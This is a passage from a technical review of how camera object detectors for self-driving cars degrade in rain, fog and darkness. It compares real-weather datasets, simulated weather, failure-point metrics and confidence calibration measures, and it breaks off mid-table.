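Taylor and colleagues tested YOLOv8x on BDD100K, where day and night images come from the same kind of dashcam. They chose a threshold meant to keep the miss fraction within 20% on clear days. At the same threshold, the miss fraction at night was 28 to 36%. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* also reports that YOLOv5 often failed to detect the test vehicle at night, although nearly half of the detector's training images showed night scenes.

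### Rain, object by object

Brophy and colleagues, from the universities of Galway and Limerick and the car-parts maker Valeo, did the most detailed work on real images of rain. They compared 2,903 rainy images from BDD100K with 27,365 dry ones, all taken by day to rule out the effect of darkness. They tested seven detectors: four sizes of YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN, DETR and a fast one-stage model called RTMDet. All seven had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and none on BDD100K. The team discarded every box with a confidence score below 0.25, as a vehicle might.

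Rain made almost no difference to the overall scores, and YOLOv8m's AP at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 0.311 to 0.313. All seven detectors missed a slightly smaller share of objects in rain than in dry weather. The exception was large objects (more than 96 × 96 pixels), for which RTMDet's strict AP fell from 0.512 to 0.448, the biggest drop in the study.

The team also measured average recall, which fell by about 1% in rain. Because this measure also requires boxes to fit tightly, its apparent conflict with the finding on misses would be explained if the detectors found as many objects as before but placed the boxes less accurately. The team's breakdown of errors supports this explanation. In rain, six of the seven detectors made more position errors, and all seven made fewer classification errors.

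To see why, Brophy and colleagues cut objects out of the images and compared them with their immediate surroundings. They could do this only where BDD100K has pixel-level labels, which left 210 rainy images and 1,905 dry ones. Objects were about 5% brighter in rain. Pixel values varied 12% less within objects and 14% less in the background, which suggests less texture in both. The contrast between object and background fell slightly, but the drop was statistically significant in only one of two tests. The team cautions that one dataset can't establish which of these changes affects detection.

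Brophy and colleagues conclude that rain is not systematically harmful to detection. Their conclusion applies to BDD100K's rain images, which are loosely labelled and mostly filmed through a windscreen. The rainy and dry images also show different streets and traffic, so easier scenes in the rainy images may be offsetting some of the harm, as seems to happen in ACDC's fog images.

Tremblay and colleagues' YOLOv2 scored about half as well on rainy nuScenes images as on clear ones, and training on rendered rain hardly helped. Mirza and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on real nuScenes images, nearly a quarter of them rainy. Its mAP50 was 60.2 in rain, only 10% below its daytime score of 66.8. This suggests that much of the loss in ordinary rain occurs because detectors have not been trained on it, and that real rainy images can correct this where rendered ones could not. However, the two teams used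 different detectors and selections of images. If Mirza and colleagues' training and test halves shared some scenes, near-identical frames may also have raised their score.

### What recorded images can't show

Recordings are good evidence about conditions that drivers meet often. Thousands of real images show that detectors perform markedly worse at night, and that ordinary daytime rain affects detection much less when the camera is behind a clean windscreen.

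Dangerous weather and recordings of it are both rare. Sakaridis and colleagues went through BDD100K's 10,000 pixel-labelled images by hand and found 213 with rain and only 23 with fog. Mirza and colleagues tested on 199 rain images from Waymo and reported no score for pedestrians in them. ACDC has 1,000 foggy images, but they come from several days of driving. Images from the same morning share the same fog, so the set shows far less about how results vary than 1,000 images from different foggy days would.

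Combinations of conditions are even rarer. ACDC covers one condition at a time by design, so it has no foggy nights, and Brophy and colleagues excluded night images. None of these results isolates rain at night, with wet glass and oncoming headlights, although these conditions are common on winter commutes in much of the world.

The weather labels are also too coarse for engineering. A manufacturer that wants to limit its system to visibility above 200 metres needs to know how the miss fraction changes as visibility falls. That requires a visibility reading for each image, but BDD100K labels fog only as "foggy". Its "rainy" label gives no rainfall rate, so drizzle and cloudbursts are averaged together. For this reason, Brophy and colleagues call for datasets with much more detailed weather records.

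The hardest problem is that annotators can't label what they can't see. ACDC's clear-weather images only partly solve it, because they come from a different drive. They could show annotators a kerb or lamp post hidden by fog, but not a pedestrian who was there only on the foggy day. That pedestrian stayed unlabelled unless the car later came close enough for her to be visible in the video.

Labels from a second sensor can reduce this bias. The nuScenes annotators used lidar data as well as images. Lidar does not need daylight, so the night labels can include people and cars that barely show up in the camera image. This may partly explain why the night loss is larger on nuScenes than on ACDC. If so, the larger figure is closer to the loss in real driving, because a vehicle still has to avoid pedestrians that its camera can't pick up.

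## Can simulated weather show where a detector starts to fail?

A tester can add artificial fog to a clear photograph, thicken it in small steps, and note the step at which the detector starts to fail. The tester knows where every labelled pedestrian is, however thick the fog becomes, and nothing else in the image changes, so any change in the detector's output comes from the fog. Recordings of real weather rarely allow this, because the scene changes along with the weather. It remains unclear whether artificial fog affects a detector as real fog does.

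### Four ways to make bad weather

| Method | How the tester sets the severity | Do the labels still fit? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filter | A number from 0 to 1 | Yes | Often looks artificial |
| Physics-based rendering | Rainfall in mm an hour, or visibility in metres | Yes | Leaves out effects such as wet roads |
| Generative image editing | A written instruction | Not always | Can change the scene itself |
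| Driving simulator | Settings in per cent | Yes | Simplified scenes and weather |

An image filter changes pixel values by fixed rules, such as dimming the whole picture to imitate night. Corruption benchmarks apply filters at a few fixed levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed such a benchmark for neural networks in 2019, and Michaelis and colleagues made one for driving the same year. Pettersen and Zhu (2026) point out in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* that fixed levels show how often a detector fails at each level, but not the severity at which it starts to fail.

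Physics-based rendering calculates how a given amount of rain or fog would change the light in a photograph. Generative editing uses an AI image model to alter the photograph, following an instruction such as "add heavy rain". A driving simulator builds the whole street in software, so the tester can also move the sun, the car and anything parked beside the road.

### Rain by the millimetre

Halder and colleagues built their 2019 renderer because no dataset combined labelled objects with systematically recorded rainfall rates. Their program takes a clear image and the distance to whatever each pixel shows. It first fades the distant parts of the scene, as thin fog would. A particle simulator then calculates the path of every drop at least 1 mm across. For each drop, the program picks the best match from a library of 20 streaks, stretches it along the drop's path, blurs it if the drop is out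 of focus and sets its brightness from the estimated light around the drop. Finally, it restores the image's average brightness, because a real camera would adjust its exposure.

In 2020, Tremblay and colleagues ran six detectors on 7,481 KITTI images with this kind of rain. At 200 mm an hour, every detector lost at least 12% of its clear-weather score, and three of them lost 25 to 30%. Faster R-CNN was one of the two least affected. Rain that heavy usually lasts only a few minutes outside the tropics. The rendering was slow, taking about two minutes on a single processor core for one image at 100 mm an hour.

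The rendered streets looked dry, so the team also tried CycleGAN, a network that learns from examples to turn dry scenes into rainy ones. They asked 67 people to rate how realistic the rain looked and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs scored 0.77, CycleGAN 0.68, the two methods combined 0.52, and physics-based rendering alone 0.44. But CycleGAN drew the reflection of a nonexistent pole in one image, and it gives no control over how hard it rains, so it is the least useful of the three for finding the point where a detector starts to fail.

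### The average first failure coefficient

Pettersen and Zhu's method searches for the failure point directly. They call the result the average first failure coefficient (AFFC). It uses seven filters from a free software library called Automold: fog, rain, snow, darkness, brightness, sun flare and shadow. For one detector and one filter, the procedure is:

1. Run the detector on a clear image and store the class and box of its best detection.
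2. Apply the filter at intensities of 0, 0.025, 0.05 and so on up to 1, and run the detector each time.
3. Stop when the class changes or the new box no longer overlaps the stored one by more than a set tolerance. This intensity is the image's first failure coefficient (FFC).
4. Average the coefficients over all the images.

In symbols, with $M$ for the detector, $\phi(x,i)$ for image $x$ after filtering at intensity $i$, and $T$ for the set of test images:

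$$\mathrm{FFC}(x)=\min\{\,i : M(\phi(x,i))\not\approx M(x)\,\},\qquad \mathrm{AFFC}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathrm{FFC}(x)$$

Suppose the detector finds a car in the clear image. As the fog thickens its box drifts a little, but stays within the tolerance up to 0.35. At 0.375 the detector labels the car a truck, so the coefficient for this image is 0.375. (The published pseudocode adds up step numbers, which would be 15 here, so its total has to be multiplied by the step size.)

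A binary search, which halves the remaining range each time, would need about 6 runs per image, while the step-by-step search needs up to 41. It works only if a detector that fails at one intensity also fails at every higher one, and Pettersen and Zhu don't know whether detectors behave this way. Their snow results give a reason to doubt it, because average confidence dropped sharply between intensities of 0 and 0.025, then rose again gradually as the simulated snow got heavier.

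They tested four detectors on 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO. The table gives the AFFC, with the standard deviation across images in brackets:

| Filter | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.61 (0.28) | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.54 (0.25) |
| Rain | 0.62 (0.20) | 0.40 (0.24) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.40 (0.21) |
| Snow | 0.37 (0.18) | 0.15 (0.18) | 0.19 (0.23) | 0.13 (0.20) |
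| Shadow | 0.51 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.21) | 0.20 (0.25) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| Sun flare | 0.84 (0.14) | 0.53 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.55 (0.37) |
| Brightness | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.24 (0.32) | 0.17 (0.28) |
| Darkness | 0.99 (0.02) | 0.91 (0.24) | 0.89 (0.24) | 0.89 (0.28) |
| Average of the seven | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

Faster R-CNN came first on every filter. Detectron2 came last overall, but it is a software library that offers many detectors, including versions of Faster R-CNN, so the name does not identify the model. If the team ran one of those versions, training and settings would explain more of the gap between first and last place than design would.

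### Stable is not the same as correct

The AFFC compares the detector's output on the simulated-weather image with its output on the clear image, and does not use the labels. A pedestrian the detector missed in clear weather therefore never counts as a failure, and a broken detector that drew the same box on every image would score 100%.

The search also follows only the best detection in each image. If that is a large car nearby, the detector can miss every pedestrian in the scene without affecting the score. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that this restriction may have caused errors and suggest extending the method to several objects.

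Faster R-CNN seems stable. It held up well in Tremblay and colleagues' rendered rain and in Mahin and colleagues' tests on real bad weather. But YOLO11m still outscored it in the real-weather tests, so a high AFFC would not have identified the better detector.

The score also depends heavily on the images. In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested detectors that a university racing team had built on YOLOv5s to find traffic cones. The version without bad-weather training had an AFFC of 83.9%, about twice what YOLOv5s reached on the first set of images. For snow, it reached 72%, compared with 19% for YOLOv5s on the first set. The filters were the same, so the difference must come from the cones, the racetrack images and the team's training.

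Training on synthetic bad weather raised the cone detector's average to 89.6%. Most of the gain came from brightness and from sun flare, where the AFFC rose from 65% to 92.5%. Performance in snow got slightly worse, and further rounds of training brought no overall improvement.

### What the average hides

Take two detectors and four foggy images, with invented numbers:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | AFFC |
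|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Detector B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Detectors A and B have the same AFFC, but at an intensity of 0.2, detector A still works on every image, while detector B has already failed on one in four.

The standard deviations suggest that the real results contain many images like the fourth one. For YOLOv5s and brightness, the average is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.32. These figures would result if 75 of the 100 images failed at 0.05 and the other 25 failed at 0.80. The actual distribution may be different, but a standard deviation larger than the average means that many images fail well below the average.

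Faster R-CNN's average failure point in fog is 0.70, from which Pettersen and Zhu conclude that it can be expected to fail in fog thicker than 70%. They call this limit "actionable safety information", but it is a poor limit because some images fail well below the average. If the failure points followed a bell curve, half the images would have failed by 0.70 and about one in six by 0.52, and the limit would have to be about 0.40 to keep failures to 5% of images. Pettersen and Zhu do say that the standard deviation may be needed to set a safe limit. Publishing the share of images that fail at each intensity would be simpler.

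### Half intensity of what?

An intensity of 0.5 has meaning only within the filter that produced it. If a programmer doubled the range of the fog filter, so that the old maximum became 0.5, Faster R-CNN's coefficient would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 without any change in the detector. An average across the seven filters, such as 71.9%, has the same problem because it depends on where each filter's scale ends.

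Some of the scales are also uneven. In rain, the confidence of all four detectors dropped abruptly at about 0.4 and 0.6, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to jumps in the filter. In shadow, the standard deviation of Faster R-CNN's failure point was only 0.04, so it failed at around 0.5 on nearly all 100 images, although they showed very different scenes. A similar jump in the shadow filter at that point would explain this better than any property of the detector.

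The darkness results are the most misleading. All four detectors scored between 0.89 and 0.99, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that they can operate effectively at night. In real recordings, night was the worst condition for all five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested. The results probably differ because a darkening filter scales down an image taken in daylight. Dimming the image to a tenth of its brightness divides both the contrast and the noise by ten, so a pedestrian stands out from the noise as clearly as before, until the pixel values become so small that rounding erases the pedestrian. In a real camera, a tenth of the light would cut the signal-to-noise ratio to about a third. The filter also leaves out motion blur and oncoming headlights.

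Pettersen and Zhu accept that their simulated weather intensities need to be matched to physical measurements, such as metres of visibility for fog and millimetres per hour for rain. Until then, an engineer can't turn an intensity coefficient into a limit for an operational design domain.

### Stopping in time for a stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, measured failure in metres of road. The team, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the driving simulator CARLA to send a car towards a stop sign at 30 miles an hour. The detectors had to recognise the sign while the car could still stop comfortably. The stopping distance in metres is

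$$d=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250\,f},$$

where $s$ is the speed in kilometres an hour, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second, $d$ is about 26 metres on dry asphalt ($f=0.75$) and 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f=0.25$).

Five detectors processed each approach: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and the faster RT-DETR. A run was safe if their mean confidence in the sign reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres away and stayed at or above that level. This test is strict because if one detector misses the sign completely, the other four must average 0.94.

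The first round covered 972 scenes, made up of every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, with the sign either in full view or hidden to one of three degrees. Fog and a low sun did the most harm. A second round of 1,056 scenes added more extreme weather and signs with altered colours, contrast and texture. Five of the cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe show how much the weather contributed:

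| Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hides the sign | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Dense fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

With the ambulance in place, the detectors were already 12 metres too late on a clear day, and the worst weather added only about 2 metres. Fog had a clearer effect on the altered sign, cutting confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to almost zero. But all the failures the team describes in detail involve a partly hidden or altered sign, so they do not show at what point fog alone would make the car stop too late.

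The team also used the dry-road stopping distance in every scene, including the wet ones. Their formula gives about twice that distance for wet asphalt, so the car might have stopped beyond the sign in some of the rainy runs that passed.

Confidence did not always rise as the car approached the sign. On the rainy night it reached 0.68 at 16.5 metres, then fell to 0.55 at 13.5 metres. Confidence also dropped in one of two drives in a real car, where the mean fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign and then recovered. In both drives a person stood partly in front of the sign, and Vassilev and colleagues report no bad weather, so the drives support the findings about hidden signs but not those about fog. They also acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur.

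### Does synthetic weather look real?

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, compared two filter libraries, imgaug and albumentations, with four generative editors. Each method added fog, rain, snow and night to the same 40 clear images from ACDC. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then compared each result with the original. They accepted it if the weather was convincing and the scene otherwise unchanged. The table gives the share of verdicts that were favourable, with Alibaba's Qwen, the best editor overall, in the middle column:

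| Condition | The two filter libraries | Qwen | Real ACDC images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 62–64% | 98% | 99% |
| Rain | 19% or less | 93% | 93% |
| Snow | 19% or less | 93% | 92% |
| Night | 13–16% | 96% | 100% |

The filters were nearly convincing only for fog, which makes sense because fog mainly lowers contrast. Ruck and colleagues did not test Automold, but it also applies fixed rules, so its snow and night effects probably have similar weaknesses.

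Qwen's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The judges had an easier question for the real images than for the synthetic ones, since they only had to say whether the weather was convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99% of the real images but only 44% of the synthetic ones across all six methods, so it may have noticed flaws that the other two judges missed. No people judged the images.

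A second test measured the distance between synthetic and real bad-weather images in the internal representation of CLIP, a widely used vision model. The generative editors' images were again much closer to the real ones than the filters' images were. For night scenes, though, even the best editor's images were about 65 times as far from real images as other real images were. Ruck and colleagues suspect that the measure handles darkness badly, but their experiment can't rule out that the synthetic night images had flaws that the judges missed.

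The reasons for rejection matter more for testing a detector. When the judges rejected an image from imgaug, it was almost always because the weather looked fake. When they rejected one from Qwen or OpenAI's editor, it was usually because the scene itself had changed. If an editor removes a cyclist while adding snow, the cyclist's label remains, and the test wrongly counts a miss against the detector. Ruck and colleagues also did not test whether the editors can produce a requested severity, which any step-by-step search for the failure point needs.

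### Do simulated losses match real ones?

An image can look real to a person and still affect a detector differently from real weather, so the more direct check is to compare the losses. Tremblay and colleagues' results for YOLOv2 allow a rough comparison:

| Rain | Loss of mAP |
|---|---|
| Rendered, 200 mm an hour | 41% |
| CycleGAN plus rendered, 100 mm an hour | 78% |
| Real, from nuScenes | 50% |

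The loss in real rain falls between the two simulated losses, but this only weakly supports either method. Nobody measured how hard it was raining in the real images, which came from only 15 scenes and showed drops on the lens rather than falling rain. An earlier table in the same paper gives different scores for real rain, which work out to a loss of 55%. The two simulations' results differ by almost a factor of two, so the choice of method can matter more than the amount of rain.

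Ruck and colleagues cite work by von Bernuth and colleagues, who rendered fog and snow from a three-dimensional model of the scene and found that detection degraded much as it does in real conditions. Results for rain are less encouraging, since training on rendered rain helped YOLOv2 far less in real rain than in rendered rain.

### When a first-failure point is a limit

Most simulated weather leaves something out. Rendered rain has no drops on the lens, and rendered fog has no headlight glow. If the effects it does include are accurate, a detector that fails at a simulated visibility of 100 metres will probably also fail in real fog of that density, or even in thinner fog. The failure point is an upper bound on what the detector can handle, and a manufacturer could use it to rule out an over-ambitious operational design domain. A pass at 100 metres proves much less, because the missing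 effects might still cause a failure in real fog. The upper bound does not hold if the simulation exaggerates the effects of weather, as the combination of CycleGAN and rendered rain may do.

Even this one-sided bound requires a physical unit for severity and a definition of failure based on the labels and the vehicle's own confidence threshold. The bound must also come from the share of images that fail, because an average can't provide it. If none of 100 randomly chosen images fails at a given fog density, the failure rate for similar images in the same simulated fog is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Fog suits this test best because its physics is simple and its severity can be expressed directly as visibility in metres.

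The published AFFC values do not meet these conditions. They can rank detectors by how steady each one's best detection is on the same images under the same filter. They do not show which detector misses the fewest pedestrians, whether rain is more dangerous than snow, or how much real fog a car can safely drive in.

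## Why can a detector's confidence mislead in bad conditions?

A vehicle can't count its detector's misses or false alarms while driving, because nobody is labeling the images. Its tracker and planner can instead use the confidence score on each box to decide how far to trust the box. For example, a tracker may wait for a second sighting of a cyclist scored 0.4 but act at once on one scored 0.9. This works only if a score of 0.9 is as reliable on a rainy night as it was in the images engineers used to tune the system.

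### Calibration and expected calibration error

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the boxes it scores 0.8 should match a real object. It is overconfident if fewer do and underconfident if more do.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Evaluators sort the boxes into bins by score, then compare each bin's average score with the share of its boxes that are correct. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

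$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of boxes in bin $m$, and $N$ the number of boxes in total. $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct boxes in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average score. Here is an invented detector with 100 boxes in two bins:

| Bin | Boxes | Average score | Correct boxes | Share correct | Gap |
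|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.5 | 60 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score 0.5 or more | 40 | 0.90 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. Confidence scores are off by 0.20 for the boxes a vehicle is most likely to act on, but the average is lower because there are more low-score boxes, whose scores are off by only 0.05.

### Wrong boxes, misplaced boxes and missing boxes

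Suppose a detector on a wet street at night mistakes the reflection of tail lights for a car and scores the box 0.9. That score is too high, and *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident in this way. If such mistakes are common, fewer than 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 will be correct, and the expected calibration error (ECE) will reveal the gap.

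The detector also finds a cyclist and scores her 0.9, but it places her box too far left by a quarter of its width. The IoU is 0.6, so the box counts as correct, and ECE counts it the same as a perfectly placed one. The planner may still misjudge whether she is in the vehicle's lane.

When a detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, it produces no box and therefore no score. ECE averages over boxes, so the miss doesn't affect it. The invented detector above would have an ECE of 0.11 whether it had missed nobody or 500 people. A detector that finds one pedestrian in ten, and gives that one a score of 1.0, has a perfect ECE of zero.

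### From clear daylight to bad weather

Mahin and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) of their five detectors, which were trained only on clear daytime images. They counted a predicted box as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the labeled box was above 0.5.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
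| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The three YOLO models have a low ECE in clear weather and a lower one in every kind of bad weather. The results for people are very different:

| Detector | Precision, clear | Precision, night | Recall, clear | Recall, night |
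|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| YOLO11m | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| DETR | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

At night, about 300 of the roughly 400 boxes that YOLO11m labelled "person" were right, a similar share to daylight. But the images contained 829 people, so it missed about 530. Its expected calibration error (ECE) still improved, from 0.021 in daylight to 0.014 at night. The ECE covers all four classes, and cars outnumber people in the night images by more than two to one, so the figure for people alone may be different.

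Precision probably held up because the people the detector still reported at night were closer or better lit. The evaluation software may also have kept precision up by choosing a new threshold for each condition. Either way, the boxes that reached the vehicle's software would be about as trustworthy as before, even though the detector missed most of the people.

Faster R-CNN and DETR had a high ECE even in clear weather, and it rose in all four bad conditions. Their precision for cars fell from 0.48 and 0.40 in clear weather to 0.18 at night, and their confidence scores evidently did not fall enough to match. Both detectors missed people and were overconfident about the boxes they did report.

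### How low-score boxes can hide an error

Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO models have the more reliable confidence scores in bad weather. They may be right, but a very low expected calibration error (ECE) can also come from counting many boxes that no vehicle would use.

Take the invented detector again and add 900 boxes scored 0.01, of which 9 are correct. These boxes are perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. The lower bin now holds 960 boxes with an average score of 0.028 and a share correct of 0.025, so its gap shrinks to 0.003. The upper bin has not changed, but it now contributes only 4% of the boxes:

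$$0.96\times 0.003+0.04\times 0.20\approx 0.011$$

The ECE has fallen from 0.11 to 0.011, although the boxes scored 0.9 are still right only 70% of the time.

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) demonstrated the same effect on real detectors in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*. They padded each image's list of detections with one-pixel dummy boxes that had a score of zero. Calibration error fell as they added more, while AP stayed the same. Real lists can be long enough for this to matter. One of their detectors, ATSS, produced 86 boxes per image on a test set that averaged 7.3 objects per image.

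This explanation of the YOLO results is an inference, because Mahin and colleagues do not state which boxes they counted or how many bins they used. At night, YOLO11m's precision and recall imply that it reported four or five boxes per image. If the ECE covered 150 boxes per image (a number chosen only for illustration), most of them with scores near zero, the reported boxes would make up about 3% of the total, and an average error of 0.30 in their scores would add only 0.009 to the ECE. Thinner traffic could also explain why the ECE fell in bad weather, since an image with fewer cars has a larger share of low-score background boxes.

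Low-score boxes can't have diluted DETR's results in this way, because an ECE of 0.58 that comes from overconfidence requires an average score of at least 0.58. The ECE table may therefore compare long lists of mostly low-score boxes from YOLO with short lists of confident ones from DETR. Recalculating ECE only on boxes above each detector's operating threshold would show how much of the difference is real.

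### Measures designed for detection

ECE was designed for classifiers, which give one answer for every image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) adapted it for detectors as detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which compares the average score in each bin with the bin's precision. The bins can also divide boxes by position and size, so that overconfidence about small boxes can't cancel out underconfidence about large ones. Mahin and colleagues calculated D-ECE with bins for the score alone and called it ECE.

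D-ECE still ignores how well each box fits, provided the IoU is above the cut-off. Oksuz and colleagues therefore proposed localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE), which multiplies precision by the average IoU of the correct boxes:

$$\mathrm{LaECE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|D_j^c|}{|D^c|}\,\Bigl|\bar p_j^{\,c}-\mathrm{precision}^c(j)\times\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}^{\,c}(j)\Bigr|$$

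Here $D^c$ is the set of boxes of class $c$, $D_j^c$ is the subset in bin $j$, and $\bar p_j^{\,c}$ is the average score in that subset. There are $K$ classes and $J=25$ bins. If boxes scored 0.9 are right 80% of the time, and the correct ones have an average IoU of 0.75, the gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 under D-ECE but 0.90 − (0.80 × 0.75) = 0.30 under LaECE. LaECE also gives every class equal weight, so poor calibration on pedestrians still raises the error when cars are well calibrated and far more numerous.

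A year later, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, removed the IoU cut-off as well. Their measure, LaECE₀, compares each bin's average score directly with its average IoU. In their example, two detected cars have boxes with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The ideal scores are 1 and 0 under D-ECE, 0.74 and 0 under LaECE, and 0.74 and 0.48 under LaECE₀. The last pair is more informative because the second box does mark a car, though poorly.

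A confidence score that includes the fit of the box is harder to use for braking. A score of 0.6 could describe a pedestrian who is certainly there but has a loose box, or a tight box around something that may not be a pedestrian. A planner would treat these cases differently, so it needs one score for whether the object exists and another for how well the box fits.

Detectors' calibration rankings also depend on the confidence threshold. Of five detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared, one had the worst D-ECE at 0.30, the threshold most studies used, but the best at 0.70. Many studies also calculated D-ECE on boxes scoring above 0.30 but AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, so the two measures were based on different sets of boxes.

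To account for missed objects, both teams report a separate error called localisation-recall-precision (LRP), which rises with misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes. Co-DETR was the best calibrated of the 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared. At its operating threshold, it had a precision of 89.9% but still missed 22.7% of the objects in ordinary COCO images, with no bad weather added.

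### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

If a detector is overconfident in a consistent way, its developers can correct the scores without retraining it. They run it on labelled images that it did not train on, compare its scores with its accuracy, and use the results to adjust every later score.

Temperature scaling learns a single number, $T$. It converts a score $p$ to log-odds, divides by $T$ and converts back:

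$$p'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At a temperature of $T=2$, a score of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). A score of 0.10 rises to 0.25, because a temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can lower all the scores together.

Isotonic regression can apply a correction of any shape, as long as it never reverses the order of two scores. Suppose a detector gives equal numbers of boxes scores of 0.6 and 0.7, but 60% of the first group are right and only 55% of the second. Isotonic regression gives both groups the average, 0.575. This flexibility usually requires more labelled data, since every part of the scale needs enough boxes.

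These corrections can be very effective. Kuzucu and colleagues tested them on Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The detector's LaECE₀ fell from 20.3% to 12.7% with temperature scaling, 9.6% with Platt scaling and 9.0% with isotonic regression. The corrections also beat the training methods designed to improve calibration.

Neither team's corrections made detection noticeably more accurate. Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on driving images from nuImages, a dataset related to nuScenes, and tested it on 45,000 images from BDD100K. A simple linear correction cut calibration error (LaECE) from 26.5% to 9.8%, but detection error (LRP) stayed at 73.5%. Taylor and colleagues point out that this detector's errors on BDD100K were mostly misses. At its operating threshold, it missed 58.1% of the objects, even though a match required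 an IoU of only 0.1, while 13.2% of its boxes were wrong.

Kuzucu and colleagues' results in rendered fog show the same split between calibration and accuracy. The team fitted the corrections and thresholds on clear images only:

| Deformable DETR on Cityscapes | LaECE₀, uncorrected | LaECE₀, isotonic | LRP, uncorrected | LRP, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20.3% | 9.0% | 57.2% | 56.8% |
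| Rendered fog | 18.5% | 10.0% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| Other artificial corruptions | 21.4% | 16.4% | 80.2% | 80.5% |

Fog raised detection error (LRP) by about 12 points, yet the uncorrected detector was slightly better calibrated in fog than in clear air. Kuzucu and colleagues scored only the boxes above the operating threshold, so the better calibration can't be explained by many low-score boxes. Even with a sensible choice of boxes, then, calibration can be better when detection is worse, which is the pattern YOLO11m showed at night.

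### When the conditions change

A correction learned in one set of conditions may not suit another. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, explains that a domain shift can make detectors overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with class and object size. Underconfidence is also a safety problem because it can push correct detections below the threshold. Temperature scaling with a single $T$ can't correct both car scores that are too high and pedestrian scores that are too low.

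Fitting a calibration method on the wrong data can make calibration worse. Kuzucu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Deformable DETR and tested it on COCO photographs. Fitting the regression on other COCO images cut D-ECE from 12.8% to 1.3%, but fitting it on Objects365, another large collection of everyday photographs, raised D-ECE to 14.2%. However, the linear correction that Oksuz and colleagues learned on nuImages worked well on BDD100K. Their Faster R-CNN was so overconfident that even a rough reduction in its scores was likely to help.

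The most detailed recent test comes from Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*. They used two detectors that predict three-dimensional boxes from nuScenes data, one from camera images and one from lidar. They fitted the corrections on normal data, then applied them to data with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three levels of severity. The table gives the D-ECE:

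| Detector | Correction | Normal data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
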